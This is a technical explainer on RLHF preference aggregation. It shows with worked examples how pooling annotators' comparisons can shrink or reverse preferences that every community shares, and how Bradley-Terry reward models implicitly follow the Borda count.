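# When aligning AI to each community's preferences conflicts with aligning it to pooled human preferences

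## What are the two targets, and how does preference data serve each?

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, then train it further so that its answers suit its users. Much of this further training uses preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers usually collect these choices from many people and merge them, so one combined standard shapes the answers that every user gets. But the people making the choices belong to different communities, which may be countries, age groups, religions, or sets of people who tend to pick the same answers. When a community's preferences differ from the combined standard, aligning a model to that community and aligning it to the pooled preferences are separate goals, and training toward one can move the model away from the other.

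### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook he keeps updating, describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process called post-training. Within that process, RLHF mostly governs style and preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

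The developers start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and they collect comparisons of its answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

Next they fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model links these scores to people's choices. It makes the chance that a person prefers y to y′ a logistic function of the difference in score:

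P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes the logistic loss,

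loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, and it lowers the average. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31. If it gave that answer only 27%, the loss is 1.31.

Finally the developers train the language model itself, which this literature calls the policy and writes π(y | x), the probability of answer y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning raises the average, over prompts and over the policy's own answers, of

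r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference, and β controls how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too hard against it ends up producing high-scoring answers that read badly.

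The size of β also determines how much the trained model's answers reflect disagreement among annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives the two equally often. The fitted scores then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The best policy gives A 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that strong optimisation can magnify small errors in how the reward combines people's judgments.

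Some developers skip parts of this procedure. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, though it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Others collect no new comparisons. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe takes its rewards from an existing open reward model, so the preferences behind that reward model carry over to a language model whose developers did not choose the annotators.

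### What drops out of the data

A comparison normally enters training as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, without the annotator's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, which is anything that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model. It gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college and whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

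If 80% of the customers have high incomes and always choose the other content, while the remaining 20% always choose the grant, the grant answer scores 1.39 below the other answer. The comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers their choice. A high-income student's choice counts the same as a low-income student's, even though the first gains only a slightly more relevant answer and the second loses advice on how to afford college.

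### The two targets in symbols

Write p_g(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a random member of community g prefers y to y′. Fit a reward r_g to these probabilities alone, train a policy on it, and the result π_g is the community target: the behaviour that best fits the preferences of g. For the pooled target, average over the communities first,

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = Σ_g w_g p_g(y ≻ y′ | x), with weights w_g that sum to 1,

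and then fit one reward and train one policy for everybody. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, write pooled preference this way for types of annotators. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same average for the answers a population gives, and add that it works only for groups that do not overlap and that together cover everyone. One cannot simply count a Kenyan under 30 once among Kenyans and again among the under-30s.

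If the annotators are a random sample of the population, w_g is the community's share of that population. In a real dataset, w_g is the community's share of the comparisons, which can vary between pairs of answers.

### Disagreement, reversal and masking

The two targets diverge most simply when communities disagree. For example, if two communities of equal size compare A with B, and 90% of one but only 20% of the other prefer A, the pooled share for A is 55%. A model that always gives A suits the first community but fails most of the second, even though 55% is an accurate average for the divided population.

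A reversal is stranger. Every community prefers A to B, and the pooled result still ranks B above A. Suppose that annotators never compare A with B directly, only each of them with a third answer C, which one community likes and the other does not:

| | A's wins against C | B's wins against C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community that likes C | 27 of 90 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Community that dislikes C | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
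| Both together | 36 of 100 (36%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to either community's data alone scores A above B. The same model fitted to the merged data scores B far above A, because most of the comparisons involving A were judged by people who like C. This pattern, in which one option does better than another within every group but worse in the merged data, is called Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth named it in 1972 after Edward H. Simpson. The reversal in this example requires an imbalance in who judged which options. If everyone had compared A with B directly, A would have won more than half the comparisons in each community, and therefore more than half overall, since the overall share is a weighted average of the communities' shares.

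Masking concerns how evaluators score a model. Wu and Bodhwani construct a question with two options and two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose A. A model answering on behalf of each group chooses A 20% of the time for the first and 80% for the second. Across both groups, the people and the model each choose A half the time, so the pooled error is zero, but the error within each group is 60 percentage points. The example is hypothetical, but it proves that a perfect pooled score does not guarantee accuracy for any one community.

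### When the pool has no favourite

With two answers, pooling at least yields a majority, barring a tie. With three it may yield no overall favourite. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to every other option in head-to-head comparison, and three voters are enough to leave a contest without one:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
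| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, which is called a majority cycle. If a like-minded community replaces each voter, every community has an obvious favourite but the pool has none. The communities need not be equal in size. In the version that Pásztor and colleagues analyse, the cycle persists as long as each type of annotator makes up less than half of the total.

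A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores it learns from such a cycle depend on which pairs the annotators compared. If they compared only A with B and B with C, A scores highest, as Pásztor and colleagues note, but if they compared only B with C and C with A, B scores highest.

The difficulty remains even with complete rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of 23 ballots over three options in which the winner depends on which of three established voting rules is used. C wins under the Borda count, A under instant-runoff voting, and B under ranked pairs. So "what people in general prefer" is not a defined target until someone specifies the rule for combining their rankings.

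### Noise around one truth, or different values

RLHF treats disagreement between annotators mostly as error. Conitzer and colleagues describe it as assuming a single true reward function that people's choices reflect, up to noise. Christiano and colleagues modeled some of that noise explicitly by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under these assumptions, annotators are interchangeable, and more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. This seems reasonable for judging whether a simulated robot has done a backflip.

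The rival view is that people often want different things. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, hold that disagreements across contexts, users and communities are often substantive, and that a single reward model reduces them to a majoritarian compromise. If so, more labels would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, distinguish predicting preferences over answers that nobody has judged from deciding how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. They argue that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with prediction.

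Standard preference data cannot show which view is right. A 60/40 split can arise because everyone finds the two answers close and picks A 60% of the time, or because 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. Both cases produce the same Bradley-Terry scores. Telling them apart requires repeated judgments from the same people or some record of who they are, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeler each. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that rate doesn't show why they disagreed the other 27%.

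Some evidence suggests that disagreement in preference data is not all noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error. The rest may not all be conflicts of values, since ambiguous wording can also cause disagreement. In mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traced experts' disagreement to their different frameworks rather than demographics, so the relevant communities may not be demographic groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical annotators in two other datasets judged similar prompts inconsistently, so some recorded choices may reflect no stable preference of any person or community.

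### One model in many countries

The choice of target matters most when one model serves people in many countries. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of its dataset was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly these labelers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to broader "human values". Their reward models predicted the choices of new labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers in the training data. This drop is small, but all the labelers had passed the same hiring process, so the result is weak evidence about users elsewhere.

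The weights w_g determine how much each country affects the pooled share. A country that supplies 2% of the comparisons can move that share by at most two percentage points, even if its people go from unanimously supporting an answer to unanimously rejecting it. A developer could weight countries by number of users, by population, or equally, and each choice can produce a different pooled target. If nobody chooses, the weights depend on which annotators are hired. Outsiders can seldom check the weights because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

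A separate target for each country would still pool the preferences of different communities. Wu and Bodhwani point out that countries contain mixed populations and that many linguistic and religious communities cross borders. Developers can split the population further, by age and religion for instance, but only if each group still has enough respondents to estimate its members' preferences.

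## How can unevenly collected data reverse a preference that every community shares?

A reversal like the one in the earlier example can happen only when there is an imbalance in who judged which answers. Statisticians found the same effect in other data more than a century ago, and their results explain when it happens and how to prevent it.

### Simpson's table

Simpson's own example comes from a 1951 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces his numbers for 52 patients, of whom 40 received a treatment and 12 did not.

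| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Treated men did better than untreated men, and treated women did better than untreated women, yet overall the treatment seems to make no difference. Each overall rate is an average of the rate for men and the rate for women, and the two averages have different weights:

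with treatment: (13/40) × 62% + (27/40) × 44% = 50%

without treatment: (7/12) × 57% + (5/12) × 40% = 50%

Men recovered more often than women, whether or not they were treated. They made up about a third of the treated patients but more than half of the untreated ones, which raised the untreated average just enough to hide the treatment's benefit. If both averages use the same mix of men and women, such as half and half, the benefit reappears, with recovery rates of 53% for treated patients and 49% for untreated ones.

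In Simpson's own table, pooling removes the treatment's advantage but doesn't reverse it. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, call this a weak paradox to distinguish it from a full reversal. A few more untreated men would have been enough for a reversal. If 8 of 14 untreated men had recovered, the same 57% as in the table, the overall untreated recovery rate would have been 10 in 19, or 53%, and the treatment would have looked harmful. Full reversals do occur in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the fatality rate among recorded cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

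In *Can you Trust the Trend?*, Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) derived two conditions that a reversal requires. The mix of groups has to change with what is being compared, as the share of men changed with treatment. The outcome also has to differ between groups, as recovery did between men and women. In preference data, the groups are communities and the outcome is whether an answer wins its comparison. A reversal can therefore happen only if the mix of communities judging varies from answer to answer, and the communities differ in how often they choose those answers.

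### A single pair cannot reverse

When annotators compare A with B directly, A's pooled share of wins, p, is a single weighted average of its shares p_g in the communities. Because the weights w_g sum to 1,

p − ½ = Σ_g w_g (p_g − ½).

If every community prefers A, every term in brackets is positive, so p is above one half even if one community supplies 99% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this pair alone sets r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)), which is then positive, so A scores higher. This pooled gap also lies between the smallest and largest gaps in the individual communities.

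Simpson's table has two averages, one for each treatment, and they can have different weights, whereas here there is only one average. But the proof applies only to a model that learns from this pair alone. In a larger dataset, the scores of A and B also have to fit their comparisons with all the other answers.

### Three answers and two communities

The following case is a constructed illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic visible. Two communities judge three answers to the same prompt, and a Bradley-Terry model with these utilities describes each community exactly:

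| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Community 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

Both communities prefer A to B by the same margin, so a member of either would pick A over B with probability σ(1), or 0.73. They disagree only about C, which community 1 loves and community 2 hates.

Now suppose that nobody compares A with B. Community 1 supplies 90% of the comparisons between A and C, and community 2 supplies 90% of those between B and C. The pooled win rates are

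A against C: 0.9 × 0.119 + 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.205

B against C: 0.1 × 0.047 + 0.9 × 0.953 = 0.862

With only two pairs in the data, the model can match both rates exactly. It scores A 1.35 below C and B 1.83 above C, which puts B about 3.2 above A. These scores imply that people would choose B over A 96% of the time, but 73% of choices in each community would go to A. If a developer trains a policy on the scores with β = 1, from a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the policy gives B 24 times as often as A. Either community's target policy would give A 2.7 times as often as B.

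More data of the same kind would not help. A million comparisons collected in these proportions would yield the same scores, only more precisely.

A much smaller imbalance than 90/10 can also reverse the preference. If community 1 supplies a share s of the A-C comparisons and community 2 the same share s of the B-C comparisons, B overtakes A once s passes about 53%. Both communities prefer A to B, but A's win rate against C is only 7 percentage points higher than B's in community 1 and 3 points higher in community 2. The two communities' win rates against C are almost 90 points apart, so a small change in how many comparisons each community supplies can outweigh their shared preference.

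Some disagreements are too mild to cause a reversal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reversal is impossible if one option's lowest success rate in any group exceeds the other option's highest. If the rates overlap, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal. For these two communities, the rates overlap once their utilities for C differ by more than their shared margin between A and B. The margin is 1 and the utilities for C differ by 6. Had the communities rated C at 0.4 and −0.4, a difference of 0.8, no allocation of annotators could have ranked B above A.

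Direct comparisons of A with B help, but for every 100 comparisons of A with C and 100 of B with C, the developer would need about 142 of A with B for A to tie. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B still leads by about 0.26. Collecting equal numbers of comparisons for every pair can therefore still reverse the shared preference if different people judge different pairs.

One could ask whether the pooled ranking might still be the right one for the population as a whole. For Simpson's patients, the answer depends on cause and effect. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, proved that an action which raises the chance of an outcome in every group also raises it in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change who is in which group. Treating a patient does not change the patient's sex, so a drug that helps both men and women helps people. Likewise, showing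 someone A instead of B does not move them to another community. The lead of B in the example reflects who judged B, and a developer who replaced A with B would make both communities worse off. (Communities that researchers define afterwards, from the very choices in question, are a harder case.)

### Why the gap shrinks even with equal shares

If each community supplies half of the comparisons for both pairs, A beats C 55% of the time and B beats C 50% of the time. A again ranks correctly above B, but the gap between them is only 0.2, whereas both communities put it at 1.

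| | Community 1 | Community 2 | Pooled, 90/10 shares | Pooled, equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beats C | 12% | 98% | 21% | 55% |
| B beats C | 5% | 95% | 86% | 50% |
| Score of A minus score of B | 1 | 1 | −3.2 | 0.2 |

Two communities that each have a gap of 1 can have a pooled gap of 0.2. Good and Mittal (1987), in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*, named this effect the amalgamation paradox, which occurs when the strength of an association in the merged data falls outside the range of its strengths in the separate groups. They showed that suitable sampling designs prevent it for several measures of strength. If every group has the same ratio of treated to untreated people, the paradox cannot occur for the difference between the two success rates or for their ratio, but it can still occur for the log-odds ratio.

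In this example, the gap between A's and B's Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds of A beating C minus the log-odds of B beating C. The plain difference in win rates is 7.2 points in community 1 and 2.9 points in community 2, and the pooled difference is halfway between them, at 5.1 points. But the log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100% and compresses them in the middle. Going from 5% to 12% adds about 1 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.2. One community strongly likes C and the other strongly dislikes it, so the win rates against C are near 0% in one and near 100% in the other. Pooling moves these rates to the middle, where a difference of a few points changes the log-odds much less.

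How much the gap shrinks depends on how strongly the communities disagree about C, even though C has no bearing on whether A is better than B. If the communities rated C at 1 and −1, the pooled gap would be 0.8. At 5 and −5 it would be 0.03, and the reward model would give almost the same score to two answers that both communities tell apart quite easily. In 1987, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland gave a medical example in which every group had the same odds ratio and pooling the groups halved it.

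Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, but a policy depends on the size of the gap as well as its sign. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, when the output is one of the two, it is A 73% of the time under the community targets and 55% under the pooled policy. Lowering β to 0.1 narrows the difference, with A's share rising to more than 99.9% under the community targets and 88% under the pooled policy. Direct comparisons also help, and the gap recovers to about 0.7 if annotators compare A with B as often as they compare each with C, again with equal shares.

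### Weights that depend on the option

The same reversal can occur without any comparisons or Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose that a planner knows each community's utility u_g(y) for each option y and adds them up with weights. If the weights are the same for every option and every community prefers A, then A has the higher total. If the weights w_g(y) depend on the option, the difference between the totals has two parts:

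Σ_g w_g(A) [u_g(A) − u_g(B)] + Σ_g [w_g(A) − w_g(B)] u_g(B)

The first part is positive because every community prefers A. The second part is zero when the weights are the same for A and B, but otherwise it can be negative and arbitrarily large. Suppose one community rates A at 2 and B at 1, while another rates them at 10 and 9. If the planner collects 80% of its ratings of A but only 20% of its ratings of B from the first community, and weights the communities accordingly, A's total is 3.6 and B's is 7.4.

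Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, diagnosed Simpson's paradox in general in a similar way. They proved it equivalent to unknowingly using two incompatible aggregation rules. In ethics, *Accounting for Context* (2026) considers agents who are unsure which moral theory is right and weight each theory by how much they believe it. If these weights change with the context, an agent can rank one option above another even though every theory ranks them the other way round, which the paper also explains as Simpson's paradox.

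A developer might have good reasons to weight communities unequally, for instance to give doctors more say about medicine. This is safe if the weights depend only on the prompt, because a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, and those answers all get the same weights. Weights that depend on the answer are dangerous. If doctors had more say about answers full of technical terms, and patients more say about plainly worded ones, the two communities' preferences would be weighted differently for two answers to the same medical question. Uneven data collection can create such weights without anyone choosing them.

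### How the imbalance gets into preference data

Much of the theory of RLHF rules out this problem by assumption. Halpern and colleagues treat the recorded choices as samples from the preferences of one population. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), the dataset comes from a fixed set of annotators, with one picked uniformly at random for each comparison. Under either assumption, a community's expected share of the comparisons is the same for every pair.

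In practice, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, many preference datasets come from users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. They give the example of medical experts, who are more likely to ask about niche topics and so get answers full of jargon, which they also like better than other users do. Expertise is then a confounder, a variable that influences both which answers a person judges and how they judge them.

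Few answers in these datasets are judged more than once, so A, B and C in the constructed example are best read as kinds of answer. A reward model scores a new answer by the features it shares with answers in the training data. If experts judged most of the technical answers and lay users judged most of the simple ones, the scores for the two kinds reflect the preferences of different people. Hiring could have the same effect. If a company had annotators in one country compare its spring model with a baseline, and annotators in another country compare its autumn model with the same baseline, it would unintentionally reproduce the three-answer example.

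Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much such confounding reduces reward models' accuracy. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, mostly on different sorts of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels so that every comparison was judged on both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often a labeler's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. They trained three kinds of reward model and gave each one the relevant objective as an input. At 100%, all three did well on the combinations of objective and prompt type found in the training data, but fell to just under 55% accuracy on the others, such as helpfulness judgments on prompts meant to elicit harm, where guessing would give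 50%. Accuracy on those other combinations rose as the objective matched the prompt type less often, and it rose further with designs that kept the objective out of the model's internal representation of the text.

The experiment shows that knowing who judged each comparison helps little when the groups never judge the same kind of comparison. It does not demonstrate a reversal between real communities, because it used two objectives with partly synthetic labels and measured accuracy.

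Only measurements on real annotators can show how common reversals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables contained one. But random tables are probably a poor guide to preference data, since people who choose what to ask about tend to choose what they care about.

### Which ways of collecting data rule reversal out

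Having people compare A with B directly, and fitting the model to that pair alone, always preserves the shared preference, but a developer cannot do this for every pair of answers a model might produce. A weaker condition also preserves it, which is that A and B are compared with the same other answers, equally often, by the same mix of communities.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a Bradley-Terry fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its number of wins in the data. A and B face the same opponents equally often, and the mix of communities is the same for both. Since A beats each opponent more often than B does in every community, A has more wins in the data. The fitted scores must therefore also predict more wins for A, which is possible against the same opponents only if A has the higher score.

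A stays ahead of B as long as the same mix of communities compares each of them with a given opponent, even if that mix is unfair or changes from one opponent to the next. For example, if community 1 supplied 90% of both the A-C and the B-C comparisons, A would lead B by about 0.5.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, there is enough data for the recorded win rates to be close to the true ones. Second, within each community, A does better than B against every opponent, which is true if a Bradley-Terry model describes the community but can fail if only a majority of its members prefer A. Third, the reward model can give any answer any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so their scores can contradict a unanimous preference even when the data are complete. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that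 reward models that are linear in the features preserve unanimous preferences, under suitable assumptions, in an idealised setting where the feature differences between compared answers have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions. No real dataset meets this condition, but a developer could select or reweight comparisons to come closer to it.

Equal community shares are not enough if A and B have different opponents. The economist László Csató studied this problem for sports tournaments. In *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016), he notes that counting wins and losses works well when everyone plays everyone, but favours players with weak opponents when they don't. A natural repair is to require self-consistency, which means that a ranking gives more credit for equal results against stronger opponents. In *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*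 (2017), he added a second requirement. If one player ranks above another in two tournaments, and the same players met equally often in both, the order should stay the same when the results are merged. He proved that no ranking method can always meet both requirements.

Bradley-Terry scores can fail the second one badly, as another constructed case shows:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
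| Community 3 | 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Community 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Annotators compare only A with C, C with D, and D with B, and each community supplies half of the comparisons for every pair. A model fitted to either community puts A ahead of B by 1. In the merged data, A beats C 75% of the time, D beats B 75% of the time, and C almost never beats D. Adding the log-odds gives 1.1 − 5 + 1.1, so B leads A by 2.8. The preference reverses because pooling shrinks the log-odds, as described above, for the two comparisons on which the communities differ but not for the one on which they agree. Equal contributions from each community protect a shared preference only if A and B are also compared with the same opponents.

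Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population the gold standard. It equalises the mix of communities on average, but the mix can still be uneven by chance in a small dataset. In the three-answer example, if each comparison went to a random annotator, B would lead in about 20% of datasets with 100 comparisons of each pair, and in about 1% with 1,000. If quotas ensured that exactly 50 of the 100 comparisons of each pair came from each community, B would lead in only about 4% of datasets.

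A developer who knows each annotator's community can reweight data that have already been collected. For the 90/10 split, counting each comparison from the smaller contributor five times and each one from the larger contributor as a little over half a comparison restores equal shares and ranks A first again. Reweighting works only if every community has judged every pair at least sometimes. If community 1 had made all the A-C comparisons and community 2 all the B-C comparisons, B would lead by 5, and no weights could correct this because neither community would have judged both A and B.

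Medical researchers who combine several trials usually estimate the treatment's effect within each trial and then average the effects, rather than pooling the patients. A developer could similarly fit a model to each community and average the gaps. In the three-answer example, both gaps are 1, so the average is 1 under any weights, and the gap neither reverses nor shrinks. This method requires enough comparisons from each community to fit a separate model. It also treats one unit on one community's scale as equal to one unit on another's, which choices between pairs of answers cannot establish.

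## What does a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons optimise?

Even if the same representative mix of people judges every pair of answers, which avoids the imbalances described above, the reward model still has to turn their conflicting choices into one score per answer. It does this by following the Borda count, an old voting rule that most developers never consciously chose.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

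Under idealised conditions, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to another answer drawn at random from the candidates.

The proof is short. Take one prompt, and draw both answers in each comparison independently from the same distribution over candidates. As noted earlier, a Bradley-Terry fit predicts as many wins for each answer as it has in the data (otherwise a small change to its score would lower the loss), so

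Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where E_z is the average over randomly drawn opponents z. Now define f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))]. This is the same function for all answers, and it rises with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), an answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on computing tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, but all of them assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF. The present form doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to people who disagree.

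It does need enough data and a reward model that is free to give any answer any score, as in the earlier proof about balanced comparisons. The best-fitting scores must also be finite, which Siththaranjan and colleagues ensure with a small penalty on large scores. The pairs must come from independent draws, so that every pair of answers gets its share of comparisons. The earlier three-answer example broke this condition because nobody compared A with B. The fitted ranking there was B, C, A, whereas the Borda ranking for two communities of equal size is A, C, B.

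When the conditions hold, the pooled Borda score is the weighted average of the communities' own Borda scores:

Borda(y) = Σ_g w_g Borda_g(y)

If reward models fitted separately to each community would all rank A above B, the pooled model does too. Where communities disagree, the pooled model follows the Borda count, which can produce a different ranking from a simple majority vote.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

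The Marquis de Condorcet published an example in 1785 in which the Borda count and the majority disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reproduces it:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B beats C by a wider margin than A does, 69 to 12. Adding up each option's votes in its two contests gives B 109, A 101 and C 33, so B is the Borda winner.

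If annotators with these preferences compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit scores B about 0.15 higher than A. These scores imply that 54% of people would choose B over A, but 49% would. If a policy is trained on these scores with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, it gives B more than four times as often as A.

Condorcet thought A should win, and noted that no system of points for first, second and third place could elect A without giving more points for second place than for first. This is because B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places. The mathematician Donald Saari defends B. He sets aside 30 voters whose rankings form a cycle (ten each for ABC, BCA and CAB) and three more who form the opposite cycle, arguing that the opinions in each cycle cancel out. Of the 48 voters who remain, 28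 prefer B to A.

The main question is whether people's opinions of C should affect the choice between A and B. Without C on the ballot, A wins. An election at least has a fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF the candidates are whatever answers a language model happened to produce.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If nine of the 30 voters in the first row pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 100 and A would win with 101.

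### Majority labels give a different rule

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Every pair's win rate is then 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score is the share of other answers it beats by a majority. Ranking answers by their number of majority wins is Copeland's rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls training on such labels Copeland RLHF and proves that, with complete rankings from every labeler, it always puts any Condorcet winner first and respects unanimous preferences. In Condorcet's example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first.

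However, majority labels discard the size of the majority. A 41–40 result counts the same as 81–0, so a community that makes up 49% of the annotators can lose all its influence over a pair. In the earlier example where 60% preferred A, a policy trained with β = 1 gave A 60% of the time. With majority labels, the data look as if everyone preferred A. The comparisons then don't limit how far A's score can rise above the alternative's, so the policy could give A nearly every time.

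### How a paraphrase can change the winner

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and the Borda count includes comparisons against each version. In a constructed example, a community with 70% of the annotators ranks three answers A, B, C, and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so A ranks first.

Adding C′, a paraphrase of C that everyone ranks next to C, moves the pooled target from the larger community's favourite, A, to the smaller community's, B. A still wins 70% of its comparisons, but B now wins 77% because it beats both versions of C every time. This happens even though nobody's preferences changed and nobody ranks C first.

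Whether this is a bad result is partly a matter of taste. B is first or second for everybody, while 30% put A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that one group loves and another rejects, and they mention the classic complaint that this favours bland answers. But the number of paraphrases in a dataset is a poor reason to choose either answer. Majority labels would keep A first here because A beats every other answer. When majority preferences form a cycle, though, a duplicate can change Copeland's result too.

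*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes weighting each candidate by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. C and C′ would then split the weight that C had alone. In the paper's case study, which used texts written by GPT-4o mini, adding near-duplicates significantly changed the standard model's average rewards for art and romance but barely changed the weighted model's. The method is provably stable when similar answers have similar win rates. However, somebody has to decide which answers count as similar, and two communities might disagree about that too, since a change of tone that one regards as a paraphrase could be an insult in the other.

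### Why strong preferences count for little

Because comparisons don't record how much people care, the pooled scores can favour an answer that lowers average utility. Suppose that 80% of people gain 0.1 in utility from answer y, compared with the alternative, and the other 20% lose 1.0. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, y wins by 80 to 20 and gets the higher score. But giving everyone y changes average utility by

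0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.12.

In the Pell Grant example, the high-income students are the 80% and the low-income students are the 20%. If the 80% instead gained 1.0 and the 20% lost 0.1, average utility would rise by 0.78, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank answers by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

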